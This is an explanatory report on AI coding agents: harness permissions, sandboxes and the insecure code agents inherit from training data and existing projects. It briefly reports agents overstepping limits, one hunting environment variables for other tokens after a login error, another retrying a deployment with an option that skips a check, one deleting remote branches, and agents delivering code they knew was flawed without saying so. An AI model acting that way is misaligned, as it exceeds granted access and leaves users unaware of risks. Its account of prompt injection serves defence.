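# Security weaknesses in AI coding agents: inherited software flaws and the trade-off between autonomy and security

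## What a coding agent is and what it can reach

A coding agent is a language model, an AI that generates text, connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and use other tools. A developer describes a job in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works on it over many steps until it finishes or needs an answer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Earlier coding assistants suggested a few lines of code for the developer to accept, run and test. An agent can also run and test the code itself, often with nobody watching each step.

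Coding agents raise two security problems. They pass on old mistakes because they learned to program from existing code, work inside existing projects and install existing packages. They also need substantial freedom to be useful, and that freedom lets an error or an attack do more damage.

Both problems now affect most of the profession. *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by JetBrains, which sells coding agents, found that 90% used agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026 and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), based on more than 30,000 responses, found lower use, with 66% using coding assistants or agents and 73% of those users doing so daily. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) counted more than 5 million weekly Codex users in June. About a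 fifth were knowledge workers in fields other than programming, who may be less able to judge whether a command is safe.

### The agent loop

The model in a coding agent only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program itself. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into actions and enforces permissions. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026), a study of the protections built into coding agents, describes the harness as the part that assembles the model's context, mediates its use of tools and authorises its actions.

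The model and the harness take turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), calls this cycle the agent loop. Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last day of the month. A developer starts an agent in the project folder, which is the agent's workspace, and asks it to fix the report, run the tests and push the change (upload it to the team's shared copy of the code). The job might go as follows.

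1. The harness builds a prompt, the full text that the model will receive. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the developer, the location of the current folder and, at the end, the request itself.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something. Here it requests a run of the project's tests.
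3. The harness checks the command against its permission settings, runs it and adds the output to the prompt. One test has failed.
4. The model receives the longer prompt and requests a search for the report code, then the contents of a file, then an edit to the faulty date comparison. Each result joins the prompt before the next request.
5. The model requests the tests again, and they pass.
6. The model requests a commit, which records the change in the project's history, and then a push, which sends it over the network with the developer's credentials.
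7. The model writes a short message saying that the report now works. Because the message contains no tool call, the harness shows it to the developer and the turn ends.

A bug like this one might take ten passes through the loop. Bolin says a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

The sixth step is the sensitive one because it reaches beyond the workspace, and vendors treat it differently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's machine by default has no network access and cannot write to the folder that holds the project's history, so the commit and the push both need approval. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a second model reviews risky actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a push to the session's own working branch among the permitted exceptions, but the rules block a push directly to the main branch.

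The loop also makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, because the developer's request, the project's files and the output of every command all reach the model as text in one prompt. In prompt injection, the model wrongly treats text in a file, web page or tool result as an instruction. No setting fully removes this weakness. The harness labels the items in a prompt with roles, which Codex ranks from system and developer down to user and assistant, but a label only indicates how much weight an item should carry, and the model can still give an item too much weight.

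A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older material with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. A developer who began the session with "leave the production database alone" cannot be sure that the instruction is still in the prompt hours later.

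### What lies within reach

For an agent on a developer's own machine, Anthropic gives a simple rule: whatever the user can do from the command line, Claude can do too. The agent's commands run under the user's account, and the operating system gives them that account's rights unless something else restricts them. Within reach, then, are:

- The source code, along with the history of changes to it. For many companies the code is confidential in itself.
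- Keys and tokens. Developers commonly keep the credentials for servers, databases and cloud accounts in configuration files or environment variables (named values that the system passes to running programs), where any program they start can read them.
- Package managers, the programs that download and install third-party code. Some packages run code of their own during installation, so a single command can set a stranger's software going with the developer's rights.
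- The network, which may include internal company systems that outsiders cannot contact.
- Connected services such as issue trackers, databases and a logged-in browser. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. Codex does not extend its own restrictions to these tools, Bolin notes, so each has to supply its own.

An agent may use this access even without an attacker. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task. Instead of asking for help, it searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work.

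Developers' machines were a weak point before agents arrived. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan point out that developers need elevated privileges and bring many outside components directly into production systems, which serve real customers. A compromised agent inherits that access and can move from a laptop to any infrastructure its user can reach.

What an agent can reach depends on where it runs. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex runs in an isolated container, away from the user's computer. During setup, the container can use the network and any stored secrets to install packages. The service then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. Damage to local files is also easier to undo than damage to remote systems. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic says these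 checkpoints cannot cover actions on remote databases or deployments.

Coding agents are generally being given more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that a year earlier the company's engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It says better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents become more capable and get more access.

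### Permissions and sandboxes

The traditional answer to wide access is least privilege, which means granting only the permissions a task needs. Repairing the sales report requires write access to a few files and permission to push to one branch, but not the developer's cloud tokens. Gumbley and Ryan recommend least privilege for coding agents, although it is hard to list in advance what a longer and vaguer job will need.

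Vendors put it into practice mainly through permission prompts and sandboxes. A permission prompt is a request for the user to approve an action before it runs. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files, programs and networks a process can reach. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox determines what the agent is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask the user.

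Constant permission prompts wear people down, and users of Claude Code accept 93% of the prompts they see. Vendors therefore offer an automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The reviewer's false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

A written instruction is much weaker than any of these. Many projects contain a file of standing rules for agents, and a team may rely on a rule there such as "never push to the main branch", but the model may not follow it. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, treats instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and operating-system isolation as separate layers, of which only the instructions are advisory. This distinction is sound. Soldani also calls confusion between the layers the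 most common cause of loss of control, though that is a practitioner's judgement and not a measured result.

### Flaws in the code and flaws in the tool

"Insecure coding agent" can mean an agent that writes insecure code or an agent that is itself insecure software. The two problems harm different people and need different fixes.

When an agent writes insecure code, the harm usually comes later and falls on whoever uses or operates the finished program. *PRECEPT* (2026), a study of how agents might learn from their security failures, starts from this case. The agent makes a mistake while trying to meet the requirements, without interference from an attacker, perhaps because it lacks the relevant security knowledge or misapplies it. An attacker exploits the mistake once the program is in use, and the team that owns the code has to correct it.

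Researchers classify such mistakes with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A CWE is a class of software weakness, such as SQL injection (input that changes the meaning of a database query) or a missing access check. CWE-770, one of the classes in *PRECEPT*, covers programs that set no limit on the resources a user can consume, which lets an attacker exhaust them. CWE-200 covers the exposure of sensitive information.

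A flaw in the agent itself endangers the person running it. The harness is ordinary software, and a bug in its permission checks or sandbox could expose everything on the developer's machine, even if the model writes perfect code. The vendor has to fix the flaw, and users have to install the update. Such flaws often receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. A CVE identifies one vulnerability in a particular product, whereas a CWE names a type of mistake that may occur in thousands of products.

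Many weaknesses of both sorts are inherited flaws, meaning that they come from older software and the agent did not newly invent them. They arrive by four routes:

- Training data: the model learned from large amounts of public code, insecure habits included, and can reproduce them in new programs.
- The existing code base: an agent takes nearby code as a pattern, and when *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compared secure with insecure surroundings for the same task, all five agents tested wrote much less secure code in the insecure ones.
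- Dependencies: these are the third-party packages that a program needs in order to run, and an agent may choose a version with published vulnerabilities.
- Components of the tool: the agent's own software includes other people's programs, and it may contain a known unpatched flaw, one that the original maker has already fixed but that survives in a product still shipping the old version.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

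An agent can also do harm directly, by deleting, sending or changing something it should have left alone. Anthropic gives four reasons why this might happen.

An overeager agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but takes a step the user did not authorise. In one case from the incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent retried it with an option that skips the check. Actions like this are hard to catch because each looks like reasonable problem-solving.

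An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action will affect. It may treat a shared resource as a test copy, or another person's branch as its own.

Prompt injection brings in an adversary, whose planted text diverts the agent from the user's task to the attacker's.

The fourth possibility is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it. This is a vendor's assessment of its own products, and it dates from the Claude 4.6 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

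Overeagerness and honest error are listed separately, but they can overlap. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deleted branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Anthropic attributes the incident to a misinterpreted instruction and also classes it as overeager. Its defence in all four cases is to block the action before it runs, so the cause matters little for prevention. The cause matters more for detection, because a filter that looks for hostile text may catch an injection but will find nothing when the agent was only overeager.

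Blocking dangerous actions does little to prevent insecure code. Claude Code's auto mode allows edits to files inside the project folder without calling the reviewing model, on the reasoning that developers can inspect them later through version control. These permissions would not stop an agent from leaving an access check out of the sales report.

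## Insecure patterns learned from public code

A language model learns to program by predicting the next piece of text in existing code. Much of that code comes from public sites such as GitHub, which host well-maintained projects alongside old tutorials and abandoned experiments. When a developer's request allows both a secure and an insecure solution, the model tends to follow the patterns it learned from that code.

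### How an old habit reaches new code

Default secrets are a simple case. A web application signs each user's login token with a secret key and later checks the signature to confirm that the token is genuine. Quick-start templates for web frameworks often contain a placeholder key so that the example runs immediately, and some developers publish projects without replacing it. A model trained on many examples of this pattern may repeat it in a new application, where anyone who knows the key can forge a login.

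Functional tests do not reveal a placeholder key, because the application runs exactly as it would with a strong one. A database query open to SQL injection also works correctly until someone enters hostile input.

Endor Labs, a security vendor, describes a Carnegie Mellon benchmark in which the best combination of agent and model produced working code for 61% of tasks, but working code that was also secure for only 10.5%. About five in six working solutions had a security flaw. The model was Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, and the proportion may differ for current models.

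A model trained on public code learns to write valid programs better than secure ones. Developers rarely publish code that does not compile, as Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) points out, so nearly every example has correct syntax. No similar filter removes insecure code. Old vulnerabilities stay in public projects, and some projects, such as WebGoat, are deliberately insecure. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a systematic review of research on code models, cites an audit that found 19,944 stored files whose newer versions fix known vulnerabilities, so a model can still learn from vulnerable code after a project has fixed it.

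Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) argues that later stages of training mostly do not correct these habits, because AI companies reward code that passes tests, and insecure versions often pass the same tests as secure ones. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, offers this as an interpretation and gives no evidence from inside the AI companies.

Models also learn good habits from public code. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) suggests that they handle encryption fairly well because open-source projects tend to follow standard secure practice, though safety training may also have helped. If training data explains the flaws, they should therefore appear mainly where the insecure version is common in public code. The models' defaults are not fixed, however. In the same study, adding insecure preferences to their stored memory of a user raised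 the number of weakness types in the generated code from 31 to between 36 and 39.

### Missing facts about the system

A rival explanation is that the model lacks facts about the system it is building. For example, a developer might ask for a web page that displays the monthly sales report. Company policy determines whether a regional manager may see another region's figures, and training on secure code would not teach the model that policy.

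Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security firm Theori, makes a similar point about resource exhaustion, which results from missing usage limits. In Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, he says that preventing it requires knowing how many requests per second the service should handle, which may not appear anywhere in the code.

Better training examples would help if the model has learned a bad habit, and a better specification would help if it lacks a fact about the system. Whether the secure choice depends on the system often suggests which explanation applies. A prepared statement, which keeps user input separate from the database command, is safe whatever the input contains, and a published default key is unsafe in any real application. A model can get both of these right without facts about the particular system, but it needs such facts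 to set a sensible upload limit or decide who may edit a record.

Many flaws could stem from both the developer's prompt and the example code. Theori suggests that agents omit limits on requests because these limits rarely appear in either.

### Flaws in applications that agents built

Two security vendors tested agents on whole applications in 2026. In March, DryRun Security published a study of Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent built a multiplayer racing game and a web app for tracking children's allergies and family contacts. The specifications were realistic, and the prompts gave no security guidance.

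The agents submitted their changes as pull requests, which let others review proposed changes before they are added to a project. DryRun scanned each pull request with its own tool. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability, and 38 scans found a total of 143 issues. The final scans of the six finished versions listed 53 issues, so 143 is not the number of flaws in the finished software. Nine of the issues in the web app were present before the agents started work.

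TechIntelPro's *DryRun Security Research* (2026) presented the result partly as a ranking, with Claude leaving the most unresolved high-severity flaws. Each agent built each application only once, so a second run might change the order, and the recurring mistakes are more informative than the ranking. Every agent left some sensitive operations open to users who had not logged in. In the game, all three accepted scores and balances from the player's browser without checking them on the server, and all three wrote fallback secrets into the code that signs login tokens.

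The fallback secrets fit the training-data explanation well, but other flaws fit neither explanation. Every codebase contained rate-limiting code, but no agent connected it to the application. The agents also built a correct login check for ordinary requests to the game but didn't apply it to WebSockets, the lasting connections that carry live play. They had already written the protection and had the relevant facts, so the problem was in connecting the parts.

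Theori's July 2026 study, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, covered more applications, 28 in total. It was published under the name of Theori's scanning product, Xint. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 of the applications, each either a small link shortener built from a careful specification or a small message board built from a casual request with no security guidance. The other was Gnuboard, a widely used PHP message-board system that AI had restructured to make it more secure.

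The scans returned 8,827 detections. Xint merged duplicates into 513 distinct findings, and further checks reduced these to 434. Theori says in one place that proofs of concept showed all 434 to be exploitable, but in another that it did not run live exploits. It is safer to assume that its reviewers confirmed the flaws in the source code.

The mix of flaws differed sharply between the small applications and the rewritten system:

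| Flaw class | 27 small applications (196 findings) | Rewritten PHP system (238 findings) |
|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) |
| Access control | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) |
| Weak credentials and secrets | 18 (9%) | 0 |
| Cross-site scripting and related output injection | 3 (2%) | 32 (13%) |

Secrets were the largest group of critical findings in the small applications, accounting for 11 of 23. None of the credential findings came from the rewritten system. This roughly fits the quick-start explanation, since a new application needs a key from somewhere, while an established one probably already has a way of setting it.

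Theori attributes the rise in access-control flaws to system size. An agent can easily add a check that users may edit only their own posts, but in a large system the rules span hundreds of endpoints (the addresses at which a program accepts requests), and the agent misses a few. The explanation is plausible, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast because they are shares of all findings, and resource exhaustion makes up much of the total for the small applications. Excluding resource exhaustion, access control accounts for about 18% of findings in the small applications and 31% in the PHP system.

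There was also only one large application and, unlike the others, it began as a human-written system. Some of its flaws may therefore have come from the old code or its design rather than from training. Theori labels its explanations as hypotheses. It had no human-built applications for comparison, so its results show which flaws agents leave behind but not whether people would have left fewer.

### Pass rates on isolated functions

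Veracode uses a much narrower test, which makes it easier to compare models. Each of its 80 tasks gives the model a single function with part of the code missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The model can complete the function securely or insecurely, and Veracode checks the result with its own static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. The tasks cover four languages and four flaw classes, with five tasks for each combination.

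The average score barely changed for a year, from about 55% in the first report of 2025 to 56% in July 2026. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62% across 18 models, and almost all the code compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored highest at 73%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 59%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored lowest at 44%.

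Veracode calls 73% a record and compares it with a previous high of 68% in July, but its October 2025 update gave GPT-5 Mini 72% and GPT-5 70%. The best score has therefore risen by one point in a year, and most of the progress is that more models now score close to it.

The differences between flaw classes are much larger than those between models. The July figures in this table come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

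| Flaw class | Secure in July 2026 | Secure in October 2026 | What a secure answer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87% | A sound standard algorithm |
| SQL injection | 83% | 84% | A prepared statement, whatever the input |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% | Recognising which data a user may control |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | Recognising which data a user may control |

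In cross-site scripting, an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser, while in log injection it creates false entries in the program's logs. Both flaws arise when a program fails to clean its input. Veracode argues that a model given only one function often cannot tell where a value came from, which supports the explanation that models write insecure code because they lack facts about the rest of the program.

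The low figures probably understate what current models can do. The tasks are divided equally among the four classes, so the mean of the class averages should roughly equal the overall average. In October that mean was 50.5%, well below the overall average of 62%, which suggests that the class figures include older models. A model that scored 73% overall must have passed at least 46% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks combined, even if it passed every task in the other two classes. The leading models therefore clean a good deal of input without being told where it came from.

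Results by language point more towards training data as the cause. In October, models wrote secure code in 64% of Python tasks and only 31% of Java tasks. Veracode notes that Java was in wide use before developers recognised SQL injection as a vulnerability, and suspects that public Java code contains more insecure examples. Java scores were low even for SQL injection, where the secure solution needs no extra context. But Veracode did not measure how common insecure patterns were in each language, so this explanation remains a guess.

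Training data does not seem to be the only influence. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 70%, while GPT-5-chat, which does not reason through a problem before answering, scored 52%. If the two models learned from much the same code, the gap came from something else, such as later training or the reasoning itself. Veracode suggests that reasoning works like an internal code review.

These figures describe models, not the coding agents built around them. For *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Veracode tested raw models without the tools, safeguards or human review of a working environment. An agent can inspect the rest of a project and run a scanner, and either might change the result.

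### Why cross-site scripting is common in one study and rare in another

The models Veracode tested usually failed its cross-site scripting tasks, but Theori found only three flaws of this type, including related output injection, in 27 small applications. The results are not directly comparable, because Veracode reports the share of insecure answers to tasks it designed to elicit the flaw, while Theori reports the flaw's share of all the flaws it found. Cross-site scripting could be a small share of Theori's findings just because the applications had few places where it could occur.

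An agent that builds a whole application has two advantages over a model filling a gap in one of Veracode's functions. It can see where a value enters the program and where it appears on the page, and it can choose a framework, such as React, that makes text safe for display by default.

Theori used recent models, while Veracode's class averages seem to include much older ones. Model age cannot explain the whole difference in results, though, because both studies tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) lists July scores of 68% for GPT-5.5 and 62% for the other two, yet Theori found little injection in their small applications. Task design must account for part of the difference.

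The rewritten PHP system had 32 findings in the same category. Agents seem to avoid cross-site scripting fairly well when they build a small application from scratch, but Theori's results don't justify skipping checks for it in a large older system.

### Comparisons with human code

A high flaw rate in agents' code means little unless we know how often people make the same mistakes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 human ones from repositories where agents also worked. All dated from December 2024 to July 2025. The study searched for "security smells", patterns that often accompany a weakness, in the lines added by the 8,933 requests that contained suitable Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code.

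About 2.9% of agent pull requests contained a security smell, compared with 4.6% of human ones. Hardcoded credentials appeared in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Functions that run text as code, a common source of injection flaws, appeared in 0.2% of agent pull requests and 0.8% of human ones. No class of smell was significantly more common in agent code.

Claude Code was an exception, with smells in 9.5% of its pull requests. Its median request changed 495 lines, compared with 61 to 96 for the other agents, so each request had more code that could contain a mistake. Per line, the difference from human code was negligible. The study analysed only 241 Claude Code requests, and all five agents have changed since.

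Different settings may explain why the credential result seems to conflict with Theori's finding that default secrets were the leading critical flaw. Theori's agents set up new applications, while Kraishan's mostly changed existing projects, where a change seldom needs a new key. People also copy quick-start templates, and Theori did not measure how often, so an agent could easily leave a default secret in a new project and still do so less often than a person.

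Kraishan's method searches for patterns, so it can find a password written into the code but cannot establish that a login check is missing from one of several connections. It would therefore miss most cases of broken access control, the most widespread problem in DryRun's study. The comparison supports only the claim that agents in 2025 produced certain visible flaws less often than people did. Users may also choose easier or better-defined jobs for agents.

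*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found even less change in security. It covered 4,762 agent pull requests that people had accepted or rejected without discussion, all to popular Python projects. In 98.5% of them, a scanner found the same number of vulnerabilities in the project before and after the change. DryRun, by contrast, found a flaw in 87% of the pull requests it examined.

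Much of this gap probably comes from differences in the tasks. DryRun's agents added whole features such as player accounts and saved games, while the requests that nobody discussed, about 96% of which came from Codex, were probably smaller or more routine. A net count can also hide changes in both directions. Among Cursor's accepted requests, 9.8% introduced code that lacked a limit on resource use, and the same share fixed this flaw.

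Studies of earlier tools are now mainly of historical interest. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined 7,703 files that developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, by February 2024. A scanner found no weakness in 87.9% of the code.

### What would show that a flaw came from training data

The clearest test of whether models learn insecure patterns from public code would be to train two copies of a model on collections of code that differ only in how often one such pattern appears. Both copies would then get the same later training, tasks and prompts. If the copy trained on fewer examples of the pattern produced the flaw less often, the training data would be the cause.

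In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested on a small scale whether removing insecure code from a model's training data leads it to write safer code. They took 113,811 Python functions from public projects and removed the 6% that a scanner flagged as insecure. They then trained one copy of a small model on the full set and another on the filtered set. When asked for a database lookup, the model trained on the full set wrote a query open to SQL injection, while the one trained on the filtered set wrote a safe query.

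That was the only informative comparison. The study used five prompts, and most of the answers worked so badly that the researchers could not judge their security, so they call the evidence weak. Both copies also started from CodeT5, an already trained model, and the filter could not remove what CodeT5 had learned earlier. The experiment has the right design but needs a more capable model and many more tasks.

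The wider literature suggests that models learn insecure patterns from their training code. *Bridging Generation and Training* counts ten papers that link vulnerable training examples to insecure output. Some examine the training code, some examine the output, and some change the training, but only changing the training can isolate the cause. One of the output studies found that GitHub Copilot reproduced vulnerable patterns more often than the corrected versions. Copying would produce this result, but other causes could too.

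Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, so they must test it indirectly. One test is whether the model can recognise a flaw it has just written. *Broken by Default* (2026) examined C programs that calculate how much memory to reserve without checking whether the result is too large for the computer to store correctly. Explicit security instructions improved results by an average of only four percentage points across the whole study and had no measurable effect on the memory tasks. Yet the models identified 70 of 89 flaws when asked to review the code.

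This is evidence against a simple lack of knowledge as the cause of the flaw, and the memory check rarely depends on outside facts. The paper attributes the flaw to public C code, most of which omits the check. This inference is reasonable, but the study did not vary the training data, and several of the models dated from 2024.

Finding the same mistakes in different models' code is weaker evidence that the models learned them from public code. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini with identical prompts and found nine of 17 flaw classes in code from all three. Shared training data could explain the overlap, but so could information missing from the prompts. The sample was only nine scripts, and Claude Code reviewed them with a limit of five findings per script. The total of 45 findings is the maximum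 under that limit, so the limit may explain why each model's code had a similar number of flaws.

A more revealing experiment would repeat DryRun's or Theori's tasks but give agents the facts they may have lacked: the expected load, the maximum upload size and a full table of who may see and change each record. If the agents then added the missing limits and access checks, the original prompt was probably at fault. Whether agents write a default key should not depend on these facts, so if they kept writing one, training data would be the more likely source, especially if the key matched a published template word for word.

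## Flaws copied from the existing code base

Coding agents use nearby code as a pattern. This helps new code fit into the project, but agents can also copy old flaws.

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, researchers at ETH Zurich tested this by giving agents the same task in two versions of a project that differed only in whether related code elsewhere was secure. The model, its training and the wording of the request stayed the same, so a consistent difference in the results must come from the surrounding code. Most research on training data lacks such a controlled comparison.

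### How the experiment works

One task came from OpenSC, a set of programs for smart cards. The agent had to complete a function that builds a file path by adding a short identifier to the path of the parent folder. The path has a fixed maximum length, so a function that doesn't check the length before adding the identifier can write past the end of the memory reserved for the path. The code for another type of card already contained almost the same function, which checked the length in the secure version of the project but not in the insecure version.

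GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, read the neighbouring function in both runs and reused its logic. In the secure version, it copied the check along with everything else, and the finished program passed the security test. In the insecure version, it wrote code without a check, and the program crashed. In the secure run, the agent said it would apply the existing block verbatim, so the safe result seems to have come more from the example than from any thought about security.

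The study scores each output by multiplying a series of ones and zeros:

score = works × free of flaw 1 × free of flaw 2 × …

An output scores 1 only if it works and shows none of the flaws the task tests for. The average over all tasks and repeated runs is the agent's secure-output rate. If an agent wrote 100 programs, 70 of them worked and 50 of those had no detected flaw, the rate would be 50%. An agent can't raise its rate by writing a program that refuses every request, because that program would fail the functionality test. The rate is an upper limit on real security, since each test can detect only the flaws its designers expected.

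### Web services with insecure neighbours

The first set of tasks was artificial but easy to control. Agents built 24 web services in each of four programming frameworks, for 96 tasks in total. They added each new service to a folder containing up to five finished ones. The new service didn't depend on the finished ones, and the request didn't mention them.

The researchers chose neighbours that could share at least one class of flaw with the new service. They prepared a secure and an insecure copy of each and confirmed that both worked. After the agent finished, automated attacks tested the new service for up to seven classes of flaw, including SQL injection and missing access checks.

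Agents produced secure output 3.4 percentage points less often on average when the neighbouring code was insecure than when there was no neighbouring code. The drop ranged from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbouring code raised the rate by 4.4 points on average, with the largest gain, 9.0 points, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gap between secure and insecure neighbouring code was therefore 7.8 points.

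Each agent attempted each task three times, giving 288 programs per condition, so a fall of 3.4 points is only about ten programs, and chance could move a single agent's rate by that much. The effect is more convincing because all three agents did worse with insecure neighbours and better with secure ones, and because five neighbours had a larger effect than one when the prompt told the agents to follow the existing style.

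Flaws in the neighbouring code also had no consistent effect when they could not occur in the new service. When the researchers planted only one class of flaw in the neighbouring code, agents mainly introduced flaws of that class. The increase was largest for poorly protected credentials, cross-site scripting and path traversal, which gives an attacker access to files outside the permitted folder. Agents copy particular patterns that suit the task, and insecure code nearby does not seem to make their code less secure in general.

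### Gaps in real C and C++ projects

The second set of tasks used five open-source projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. The researchers started from known memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. In 20 cases, they removed the code around the flaw and asked the agent to rewrite that code from a short description that did not mention security. They then built the program and gave it an input known to crash the original. If the new version also crashed, the agent had reproduced the flaw.

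Each case had two versions, one with the project's historical code and one in which the researchers rewrote similar passages elsewhere to make them safer or less safe. To check that these edits did not decide the result on their own, they confirmed that the original flawed code crashed in both versions and the official fix crashed in neither.

All five agents produced secure results much less often in insecure projects than in secure ones. The gap ranged from 25.0 to 49.0 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, falling from 91.0% to 42.0%. It attempted each of the 20 tasks five times in each version, so it produced 49 fewer secure results in the insecure projects. A single task can account for at most five of those, so at least ten tasks must have contributed to the gap.

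The researchers think the effect is larger here because the agent has to read the surrounding code to complete the task, whereas it could ignore the neighbouring web services. The experiment's design probably contributes too, because the missing code sat exactly where the known flaw had been and a close match existed elsewhere in the project. A complete web service has many more parts, most of which may have no counterpart in the neighbouring services.

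### Recognising a flaw after writing it

The agents could often identify the flaws they had copied. The researchers took conversations in which the agent had reproduced the target flaw in C or C++ code and continued each one in two separate copies. In one copy they asked the agent to review its code for bugs, and in the other they asked why it had written the code that way.

GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of reviews on average. A general warning or an unrelated bug did not count. In 76.5% of the explanations, the agent said it had followed another part of the project, and that part had a similar flaw.

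Agents seldom mentioned the flaw unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in the final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable outputs, and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9%. GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Other studies also found that models write flaws they can recognise. *Broken by Default* found this in code that models wrote without any insecure example beside it. In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), some models added a comment saying that the code was highly insecure and delivered it anyway. A model may therefore know how to detect a flaw but not apply that knowledge when asked to make something work.

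The agents' explanations agree with the controlled comparison but are weaker evidence, because an agent may make up a plausible reason for its choice afterwards. The review figures come only from code that the researchers already knew was flawed. They did not ask agents that had written secure code the same question, so the study cannot show how many false alarms a routine review would raise.

The researchers recommend that harnesses add a review stage after the agent writes the code. They did not test whether agents would then repair the flaws correctly. If reviews performed as they did in the study, they would miss about 30% of the flaws.

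### What security instructions in a prompt change

If the knowledge is there, a sentence in the prompt might be enough to bring it out. The ETH Zurich study tried three.

The first asked agents to explore the project and follow its structure and style. This made the copying of flaws worse, though developers have good reasons to ask for it. In the web-service tasks, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure surrounding code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ tasks, the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code widened for every agent, to between 39 and 55 points.

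The second instruction told agents to be careful with existing code and not to bring in bugs from it. In the web-service tasks, this returned Claude Opus 5 to the level it reached with no neighbours, partly helped GLM 5.3 and made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. With this warning, all three agents also gained less from secure neighbours than when told to follow the project's style. The warning probably makes agents rely less on all existing code without helping them tell good examples from bad, so they lose some of the benefit of the good ones. In a project whose code is already well reviewed, it could do more harm than good.

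The third was a general, one-sentence reminder to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. In the C and C++ tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate from 91% to 100% in secure projects and from 42% to 68% in insecure ones. With either the warning or the reminder, the five agents still had gaps of 11 to 32 points between secure and insecure projects.

A larger test of a security reminder gave similar results. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in which agents rebuild a missing function, a file or a larger part of a project. When the prompts didn't mention security, six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that both worked and was secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. The researchers then gave four of the models one extra sentence asking for an implementation free of plausible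 vulnerabilities.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

A general reminder to write secure code improved three models, whose success on memory safety and file paths rose to about half. The share of working code barely changed, so the agents did not gain security by breaking features. The reminder hardly helped when the agent had to decide which data to withhold or which outside addresses a server should refuse to contact, because it did not supply the facts about the system that those decisions need.

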